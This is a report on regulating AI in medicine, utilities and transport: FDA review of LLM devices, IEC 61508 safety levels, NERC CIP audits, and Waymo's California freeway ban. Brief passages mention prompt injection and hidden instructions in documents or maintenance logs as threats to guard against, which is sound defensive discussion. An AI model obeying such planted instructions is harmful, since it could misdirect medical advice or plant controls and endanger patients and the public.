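Neither the letter nor the summary mentions a language model. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, infers from the documents and the device maker's patents that the model turns conversation into structured entries and that conventional code calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* supports this reading because it requires any later change to keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning the same entries always give the same dose.

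If that is right, the model cannot invent a dose, but it can still record the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says her glucose is 115 and the agent records 150. A typical target range is 80 to 130, so the rules might raise a dose that should have stayed the same. By default the software limits each change to 20%, so a 30-unit dose could go up by at most 6 units, and the clinician's maximum limits the damage from repeated errors. A missed symptom could be worse. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells her to seek medical attention, but it may not lock if she mentions feeling shaky and the agent fails to record it.

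The company supported its application for clearance with software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies in which patients and clinicians tried out the critical tasks. It did no clinical testing for the application, and the public documents contain no figure for how often the agent records something wrongly. Innolitics traces the product to a randomised Stanford trial of voice-based insulin management. That trial ended in December 2022, and the company first described its use of large language models in January 2024, so the trial is only indirect evidence about the current product.

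UpDoc did not need a clinical study because its product had a close predicate, an insulin calculator called d-Nav that takes keypad entries. In its own summary, UpDoc lists voice and chat among the key differences and concludes from the tests that its product is as safe and effective as d-Nav. The FDA agreed that the two were substantially equivalent, but its decision summary lists only the supported insulins and a change control plan as differences. The plan, which the FDA authorised, covers new insulin products, languages, input methods and dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, but not replacing the language model. If the vendor withdrew the model, UpDoc would have to work out whether its replacement needed a new submission.

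The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. UpDoc had not yet made its announcement, and a search of the FDA's records would have found a "drug dose calculator", filed under a regulation for lung-function calculators. Timing only partly explains the statement, because after the FDA published its discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI.

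The most likely reason is how the FDA defines the term. In 2024 the agency used it for devices in which a generative model is integral to the output or function, and officials may see UpDoc's model as just another way to enter data, though the agency has not said so publicly. Whatever the reason, the clearance is weak evidence that a language model can safely make clinical decisions, because UpDoc's model appears not to make any.

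### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out how the agency might review products that rely more heavily on generative models. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not guidance. It proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's note, warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years after that plan.

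The paper rates the risk of a function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. The higher levels are information that urges a particular action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone who relied on it.

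Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the FDA's examples of how risk varies by use. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

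Advice on adjusting insulin is another of the paper's high-risk examples, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study. These positions are consistent if the clinician's rules set the dose and the model only collects the readings. A product whose model chose the dose would presumably need much more evidence. Covington points out that the paper does not say what evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III, so the amount is unclear.

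### Testing a device that can be asked anything

Device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative devices, the FDA acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing ..." (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

If a device gives no dangerous answer in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, its true rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That holds whether there are a million possible conversations or a trillion. But the 3,000 must be drawn at random from the conversations patients will actually have with the device, and nobody has those before launch. Even a random sample would contain few rare emergencies. If one conversation in 500 involves a possible heart attack, the sample will contain about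 six of them, far too few to show that the device handles them well.

The FDA has proposed an approach based on how medicine examines doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they will see. Testers would first run the finished product, as configured for patients, through a set of benchmarks. Testing only the underlying model would not be enough. The paper proposes ten elements, and which ones apply would depend on the device's use and risk.

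| Group | Elements | What testers might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty | How soon the device tells a patient with worsening symptoms to get help; whether prompt injection or emotional pressure draws it off task |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge; gathering information; calculation; communication | Whether it asks about kidney function before suggesting a dose, converts units correctly and explains the result clearly |
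| Generalisability | Consistency; performance across groups | Whether rewording a question changes the answer; whether an accent or limited literacy makes it worse |
| Agents | Planning and using tools safely | Whether it notices that a tool has failed, and stops for human approval before an irreversible step |

A device can be unsafe by being too cautious as well as too bold. If it sent every patient with a headache to the emergency department, it would never miss a stroke in those patients, but it would cause other harm.

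Good benchmark results would not show how the device performs in a clinic, so the paper adds what it calls clinical confirmation. The options, in order of increasing rigour, are:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow" use, in which it works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output
- conversations with trained actors
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
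- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case.

Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). But a device could match the median doctor on average while being worse at meningitis, if it is better at rashes. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, raises a more basic objection in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026): makers normally derive pass marks from a product's design requirements, and the FDA does not explain how to write those requirements for a device with such varied outputs.

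The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a premarket study tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it has any sales. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but its argument about the limits of a premarket study is sound. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

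Monitoring catches a rise in dangerous answers quickly only if reviewers read enough conversations. Suppose 0.5% of a device's answers are dangerous, and an update doubles the rate to 1%. Clinicians who review 200 random conversations a month would find about one dangerous answer a month before the update and two after it, and could take many months to notice the change. If they reviewed 5,000 a month, the count would rise from about 25 to 50, which is hard to miss. Few hospitals could spare doctors for that, which may be why the FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising. Even with enough reviews, some patients will receive dangerous answers before reviewers find the problem.

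### A confidential file on the model

Most generative devices will run on a model that somebody else developed. The FDA therefore suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which the model's vendor would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about the model. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application with the vendor's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could include the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, its guardrails and a commitment to give notice of updates. A bank's validators need much the same information, which only the vendor can supply.

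Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared the idea with the FDA's files on drug ingredients, which let a capsule manufacturer reveal its recipe to the agency without showing it to the drug company. One drawback is that the FDA's reviewers could learn about a weakness in the model that neither the device maker nor the hospital using the device knows about. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

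It is also unclear why a vendor would take part. The paper mentions vendors' "limited incentive to disclose". A vendor with many medical customers might file to win their business, but one that earns little from medicine could decide the legal work and risk of disclosure were not worth it.

### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely different advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. The commenters disagreed mainly over who should carry the burden of proof.

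The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model vendors and hospital systems, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but does not want them to become a de facto new classification system. It asks for clear criteria and worked examples, since two companies could otherwise rate similar products differently. It would also replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, so that a good score does not imply general human-like ability.

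The Chamber opposes treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. A tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment is less risky than one that changes tonight's medication. But when a patient acts alone on a tool's advice, no professional is there to catch a mistake, so it seems reasonable for the FDA to ask who the user is.

Device companies have generally wanted the FDA to work within its existing powers. Their trade group, AdvaMed, argued in an earlier round that those powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, praised the new paper and told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors.

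Groups representing hospitals and doctors want the companies that make AI tools to be accountable for the tools' safety and performance, arguing that those companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The groups' argument is strong for faults in the model or the product's design, which a small hospital has little chance of finding, but weaker for faults that appear only with a particular hospital's patients, records and staff.

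In an earlier FDA consultation on real-world monitoring, patients asked for stronger reporting of problems after launch, MedTech Dive reported. Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, also wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not they are marketed for health. At the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI, a patient advocate cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI was involved in their care, according to MedTech Dive.

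### What falls to the hospital

A US hospital's firmest duties concern privacy. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), it must have a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The contract limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect them. The hospital must also assess the security risks to its electronic records. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a consumer chatbot without such a contract has probably broken the rules. Meeting these privacy requirements does not show that a tool gives good advice.

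A federal anti-discrimination rule goes a little further, though it sets no general standard of accuracy. Since May 2025 it has required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI in hospitals. It recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially and train staff. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. In a malpractice case, however, a patient's lawyer might ask why the hospital did not follow its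 accreditor's advice.

Local validation, meaning tests on the hospital's own patients, matters because a tool's performance depends on where it is used. Suppose a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. If 7% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, about 38% of the tool's alerts will be correct. If only 2% develop it, about 14% will be correct, and nurses may start to ignore the alerts.

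In a study published in 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays, a much worse result than Epic had reported. It was a narrow statistical model, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it without FDA review.

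For a generative tool, the hospital could start with the same shadow use that the FDA proposes for device makers. It would run the tool silently for several weeks, have clinicians grade a sample of its output, and compare results across patient groups and departments. It would repeat at least some of these checks whenever the underlying model changed. McGuireWoods advises hospitals to define when the tool may act alone and when a doctor must step in, to document that oversight, and to check their malpractice cover and contracts. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic hospitals examine AI tools closely. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said "that's not always happening".

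The hospital's own checks matter most for AI scribes, which record consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In the US, scribes usually fall outside device regulation because they handle documentation and give no advice. They can still cause harm, for instance by leaving out an allergy, turning "no chest pain" into "chest pain", or describing an examination that never took place. The next doctor to open the record may treat the patient based on the error.

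Hospitals generally rely on the doctor to read and sign each note, and trials of clinicians working with AI can help show how well people catch its errors. A hospital can also test the scribe directly by comparing a sample of notes with the recordings, counting omissions and inventions separately, and grading each by how much it could affect treatment. It should also watch for new features, because an update that makes the scribe suggest diagnoses or order tests may turn the product into decision support or even a device. The hospital may not notice the change if it arrives in a routine release.

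### Europe and Britain

EU law treats more software as a medical device than US law does, because it has no equivalent of the US exclusion for decision support that a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. An antibiotic adviser that needs no review in the US could therefore need a certificate in the EU. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. In December 2025, the Commission proposed easing this classification rule. The maker must also produce a clinical evaluation, though it can sometimes use existing data instead of running a new trial. The AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply to such devices from August 2028.

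Britain's device rules still derive from older EU law and put much medical software in Class I, where the maker declares its own product compliant. However, the National Health Service (NHS) has taken a stricter view of AI scribes than US regulators have. Its April 2025 guidance says a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device and needs at least Class I registration.

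NHS hospitals in England have a more specific duty than American hospitals. Under the safety standard DCB0160, an organisation that introduces a health IT system must appoint a qualified clinician to oversee its safety, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case for its own use of the system. A companion standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to write a safety case for the product. For an AI scribe, the manufacturer's safety case might cover how often the software omits an allergy, while the hospital's would cover who checks the note, how long they have, and what happens to the patient if they miss the error.

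## What must an operator of power, water or transport show before AI touches its controls?

Nuclear operators, railways and offshore oil companies were writing safety cases long before hospitals did. Their equipment can kill people within seconds of a fault, so they can't rely on a person to review a decision before it takes effect, as a loan officer or a doctor might. Engineers in these industries therefore ask for a limit on how often the protective equipment may fail and grounds for believing that it stays within that limit, which banks and hospitals rarely have to supply.

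### Office systems and control systems

An electricity company's office systems send bills, schedule repair crews and store documents, while its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as turbines and circuit breakers. A water company's OT runs pumps and adds chlorine, and a railway's sets signals and points. If an AI assistant sends a customer the wrong bill, the company can correct it, but an AI agent that closes the wrong breaker may electrify a line that a repair crew is touching.

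Engineers often describe control and business networks with the Purdue model, which numbers the layers of an industrial network. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and the small computers that control them are at level 1. Levels 2 and 3 hold the systems that staff use to supervise one process or a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight US and foreign partner agencies, places most language models at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from the control network. At lower levels, AI is usually a narrow predictive model, such as one that checks for signs of a failing pump.

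### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. The general standard for it is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Industries such as rail, car making and chemicals have their own versions. IEC 61508 is voluntary, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats it as a benchmark of good practice.

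The operator starts with a hazard analysis. Suppose a waterworks adds chlorine to kill germs, and too much chlorine could injure customers. Engineers estimate that the ordinary control system will overdose the water about once in ten years, perhaps because a valve sticks. The company decides it can tolerate an overdose reaching customers once in 5,000 years. To meet that limit, the engineers add a safety function that must stop all but one in every 500 overdoses. It uses a separate sensor further down the pipe to cut off the dosing pump.

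Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates what a safety function must do, such as stopping a pump within ten seconds if chlorine exceeds 4 milligrams per litre, from how reliably it must do it, such as failing no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. IEC 61508 sorts the reliability requirement into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the limits for functions needed only in rare emergencies. The standard has separate limits for functions that work often or continuously, such as railway signalling.

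| Level | Waiting for an emergency: fails fewer than | Working continuously: fewer than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free running needed to show this on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 time in 10 | 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 time in 100 | 1 million hours | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 time in 1,000 | 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 time in 10,000 | 100 million hours | 34,000 years |

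The chlorine cut-off, at one failure in 500, falls within SIL 2. The SIL 2 limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. According to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controllers, engineers add up the hourly failure rates of all the parts, and the total must stay under the maximum. If a continuous SIL 2 function may fail dangerously only once in a million hours, and its sensor and valve account for 70% of that rate, whatever interprets the sensor's reading may fail dangerously only about once in 3.3 million hours.

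Useful predictive models can fall far short of these figures. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a talk for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, demonstrated a forecast of electricity demand with an average error of 480 megawatts, against peaks of 70,000 to 85,000. Grid operators keep spare capacity for errors of that size. A second model, built to identify points on a network at risk of abnormal voltage, was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points that were at risk. SIL 1, the least demanding level, requires fewer than one failure in ten. Both models were teaching examples, not tools for running a grid, and 21 cases is a small sample, but a model with a respectable accuracy score can still miss too many dangerous cases to serve as a protective system.

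### Proving a low failure rate by testing

The last column of the table is based on independent trials, in each of which the system fails with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* must be about −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

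The same rule gave a bound of 1 in 1,000 for a medical chatbot after 3,000 safe conversations. If each trial is an hour of running, showing a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. At 8,760 hours a year, a single unit would need 34 years. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

Functions that act only in an emergency can be tested much faster, but the simulated emergencies must resemble real ones in kind and frequency. Thirty simulated emergencies without a failure would support SIL 1, and 3,000 would support SIL 3. A software tester could run 3,000 in an afternoon, but 3,000 variations on a stuck valve would show very little about what the system will do when a flood knocks out half the sensors.

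The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate stays constant and that somebody notices every dangerous failure. Running 100 units side by side would cut the 34 years to about four months, but only if the units fail independently. A hundred copies of the same model reading similar data may all make the same mistake on the same day, in which case their combined hours are much weaker evidence than the same number of hours from independent units.

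High-capability AI most often breaks the assumption that the system under test stays the same. If the vendor replaces the model after 200,000 hours, those hours are evidence about a product the operator no longer uses. With a new version every six months, an operator would need 69 independent units running day and night to collect 300,000 hours on each version, and would finish just as the next one arrived. When engineers change a gasket in a valve, they can usually explain why most of the old evidence still applies, but retraining can change a neural network's behaviour in situations nobody meant to affect, and engineers have no accepted way to limit those changes. An operator could preserve the evidence by running a fixed copy of the model on its own hardware, but would miss later improvements and security fixes. The evidence would still weaken if the plant got a new pump or a different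 water source.

Conventional safety equipment doesn't go through 34 years of testing either. For hardware, engineers use field records from large numbers of identical parts and knowledge of how those parts wear out. For software, IEC 61508 treats faults as design errors and prescribes development methods that get stricter with each level, such as tracing every line of code to a written requirement. Both approaches are hard to apply to a language model, because it has no long field record in the same version and nobody wrote its billions of parameters from a specification that a reviewer could check them against. The safety argument for a language model therefore has to rely more on testing than the argument for an ordinary safety controller does.

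### Where a language model can fit

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions in operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. The agencies also note that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input may produce different outputs. An operator could reduce that randomness, but the model would still be unsafe if it gave the same wrong answer every time.

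Human operators make mistakes too, and they are not assigned an integrity level. Process engineers typically assume that a trained operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten. A language model that summarised a flood of alarms might well reduce that failure rate. This is a reason to use the model to help the operator, where its error rate can be compared with a human's, and to keep the automatic cut-off unchanged.

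The other option is to let AI run the process while a simpler, separate system limits the damage it can do. UpDoc's insulin software similarly uses ordinary code to cap each change of dose. At the waterworks, an AI controller could adjust the chlorine minute by minute to save chemicals, and the independent sensor would still cut off the pump if the level rose too high. The engineers would then only need to show that the cut-off met SIL 2, which they know how to do.

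The AI's reliability still matters. The old control system overdosed once in ten years and the cut-off fails once in 500 uses, which gives the target of one overdose reaching customers in 5,000 years. If the AI controller overdoses twice a year, an overdose would reach customers once in 250 years, twenty times as often. The AI would also trigger the cut-off twice a year. IEC 61508 allows only one use a year for equipment designed to wait for emergencies, so the engineers would have to reassess the cut-off.

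An operator can't assume that an AI controller is as good as the system it replaces. IEC 61508 doesn't allow a claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for a control system that hasn't itself met the standard's safety requirements. Supporting even that claim by testing alone would take 34 years. A cheaper solution for a water operator is to fit a chlorine pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerously high dose, so that the controller's errors either waste chlorine or leave too little in the water. Too little chlorine is also a hazard, because germs survive, so it needs its own alarm and analysis.

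### Official guidance and unfinished standards

Most of the agencies' advice is about keeping AI separate from the equipment. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. A model that reads hidden instructions in a maintenance log then has no direct way to operate a valve. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should test AI first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic rigs with real hardware attached, and only then in the live plant.

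Operators may also acquire AI without seeking it, because suppliers now build it into some control devices, which may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners tell operators to demand contracts that require vendors to disclose built-in AI features, let operators switch them off, and report signs that the AI can give improper advice.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Missing a fault and letting a generator fail in service could be much worse. The assessment gives no figure for how many faults the system may miss, so an operator who copied it would have a weak safety argument despite a good business case.

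All of this is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly fit office IT. Standards bodies have been working on this gap for several years. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, describes risks and methods but contains no requirements that an assessor could certify against. A multi-part technical specification, TS 22440, is due to replace it. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. ISO/IEC's project listing under the same title shows that the part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. Car makers are further ahead because ISO (2024) has published PAS 8800, a specification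 for AI in road vehicles that builds on the industry's functional safety standard.

Until TS 22440 is ready, an operator that wants AI inside a safety function has to persuade its regulator or an independent assessor case by case. An operator that puts a conventional cut-off around the AI can rely on IEC 61508 for the cut-off, which is probably the main reason to choose that design. In the EU, AI safety components in critical infrastructure will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027.

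### The North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can impose fines of more than $1 million a day. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity and require operators to sort their control systems by how much harm a compromise could do, restrict access and track changes. In March 2026 FERC approved a standard that strengthens protections for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026).

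None of these standards was written for AI, but they apply to AI tools that get into the protected environment. On 13 October 2026 FERC staff published the lessons from that year's confidential audits. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in protected networks. Companies generally had the tools under control but handled their access differently. The staff tied the issue to existing requirements on authorising, reviewing and withdrawing access. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* adds that the FERC report creates no new standard and that its examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Because these are general office assistants, the finding is evidence that language models are getting closer to the controls, but not that they operate them.

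The rules on changes leave a gap for vendor-hosted models. Under the CIP-010 standard, a company records a baseline for each system, including its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and manages any departure from it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering anything in the baseline. The utility could be fully compliant and still not know that the tool has changed since it was tested. The consultancy suggests treating a new model version, wider permissions or a newly connected data source as a reason to reopen the original approval. It sells such advice, but the suggestion follows from the fact that tests of one setup don't show how a changed one will behave.

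The CIP standards cover who and what can reach a control system, so a company can comply with them and still use a tool that gives bad advice. Other NERC standards offer some protection by requiring the people who run the transmission network in real time to hold a NERC certificate. A model cannot obtain one, so a company could hardly leave an AI agent to run the network alone. Dziho likewise told Texas companies that AI is a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and advised them to fit it into the existing NERC framework.

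Regulators are starting to examine the use of AI itself. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York regulators were auditing how utilities use AI because it creates new risks for critical infrastructure. NERC's most advanced AI-related proposal would instead cover computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, because of what their demand could do to the grid (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, October).

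Water has much weaker rules. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to electronic controls, and to write an emergency plan. It sets no equivalent of the CIP standards for water and doesn't require an AI dosing controller to pass any test.

### Permission in stages: Waymo in California

Road transport is the fullest example of a regulator letting AI operate dangerous machinery. Waymo's driverless taxis run on a purpose-built system, not a general-purpose model, but they raise the same problem of proving that serious failures are rare. California handles this in stages, with separate Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

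On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

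The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits but did not revoke either one, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo's city service continued, but the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the company's second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

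Real service produces far more evidence than testing before release can. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower rate. Waymo's published analyses of more than 100 million driverless miles show far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so 100 million miles can be enough for a fairly precise comparison. However, the analyses are the company's own, they average over many versions of the software, and most of the miles were probably on city streets.

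The same record would not have revealed the construction-zone problem, because cars that enter a closure without hitting anybody don't add to the count of injury crashes. Waymo's closed-course trials and phased road tests hadn't eliminated the problem either. The DMV found it by watching for a specific dangerous behaviour in service, and acted before anybody was hurt. A fleet's miles also aren't fully independent. The three cars in this incident ran the same software and met the same closure, so statistically they are closer to one failure than to three.

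A waterworks could copy much of this by letting an AI controller first make recommendations that nobody follows, then advise the operators, then adjust one pump within fixed limits. The regulator would need the power to withdraw each permission separately, and reports of near misses as well as accidents. Withdrawing permission would be harder than on the freeways, where Waymo's passengers can take a slower route, because a town still needs water that evening. The waterworks must therefore keep staff who can dose the water by hand, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. The regulator would also have fewer near misses to learn from. Half a million taxi rides a week produce many small errors, while a single waterworks might go years without a dangerous overdose and then have one that reaches the whole town.

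## Do vendors' built-in safeguards satisfy these requirements?

Vendors of general-purpose models argue that their products already come with much of the evidence a regulated firm needs. They aim this argument mostly at banks, insurers and hospitals, where the AI reads and writes documents and a professional signs the result. They seldom offer the models as protective equipment for a waterworks or a railway.

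### The vendors' case

Anthropic's product page *Claude for financial services* describes a typical set of vendor safeguards. Anthropic trains its Claude models to be safe, holds SOC 2 Type II and FedRAMP certification, and by default doesn't train models on data from customers on its business plans. Claude can link figures in its output to their source documents. It can also draft a credit memo in Excel, but the banker makes the credit decision. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2025), also promised full audit trails for financial modelling.

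Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2025) also lists a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and a "system card" for each new family of models. Each card describes the models' known limitations and the results of safety tests. Government institutes in Britain and the US have run their own tests. Business customers get audit logs and can set each employee's permissions.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google make similar offers. OpenAI has sold a version of ChatGPT for hospitals since January 2026, with audit logs and answers that cite medical literature. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot drafts doctors' notes, and its Azure cloud has content filters that customers can adjust. Google sells its Gemini models through a cloud service with comparable filters and access controls. All four companies will sign the contract that US health-privacy law requires before a hospital sends them patient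 records, but only for certain business products.

A regional bank couldn't do most of this itself. It can't retrain a frontier model, and it would struggle to hire people who can find new attacks on one. A vendor does the work once and spreads the cost over thousands of customers. If the vendor discovers a new way to hide instructions in a document, it can update its filters for every customer the same day, while a bank that built its own filter would have to discover the attack separately.

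Vendors also have some evidence that their products do regulated work well. In Anthropic's launch announcement, the chief executive of the insurer AIG reports that early use of Claude made its underwriters' reviews more than five times faster and raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. If these figures are right, the earlier process got one item in four wrong, and a regulator who demanded perfection from the AI would be keeping the less accurate method in use. But a customer's quotation in a launch announcement is weak evidence, and this one gives no sample size or definition of an error, so another insurer couldn't use it to predict its own results.

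OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is more informative. It grades models on 5,000 health conversations using criteria written by 262 doctors. A hospital could use the scores to choose between models, but it would still have to test the finished product with its own patients and records.

### Safety as a selling point

Vendors have a commercial reason to claim that their safeguards satisfy these requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability." An Anthropic information sheet presents the company's safety research as a way to keep AI reliable for enterprises. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to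 safety. That form, a public benefit corporation, requires it to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is now a listed company worth about $1 trillion, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), so its reputation for safety is worth a great deal of money.

Vendors profit from a reputation for safety, but that does not make their claims false. Makers of pressure valves profit from the same kind of reputation, and a vendor that sells to banks has a lot to lose from a public failure. A bank's validators should ask for the evidence behind a claim anyway, and the vendor's incentive is another reason to do so.

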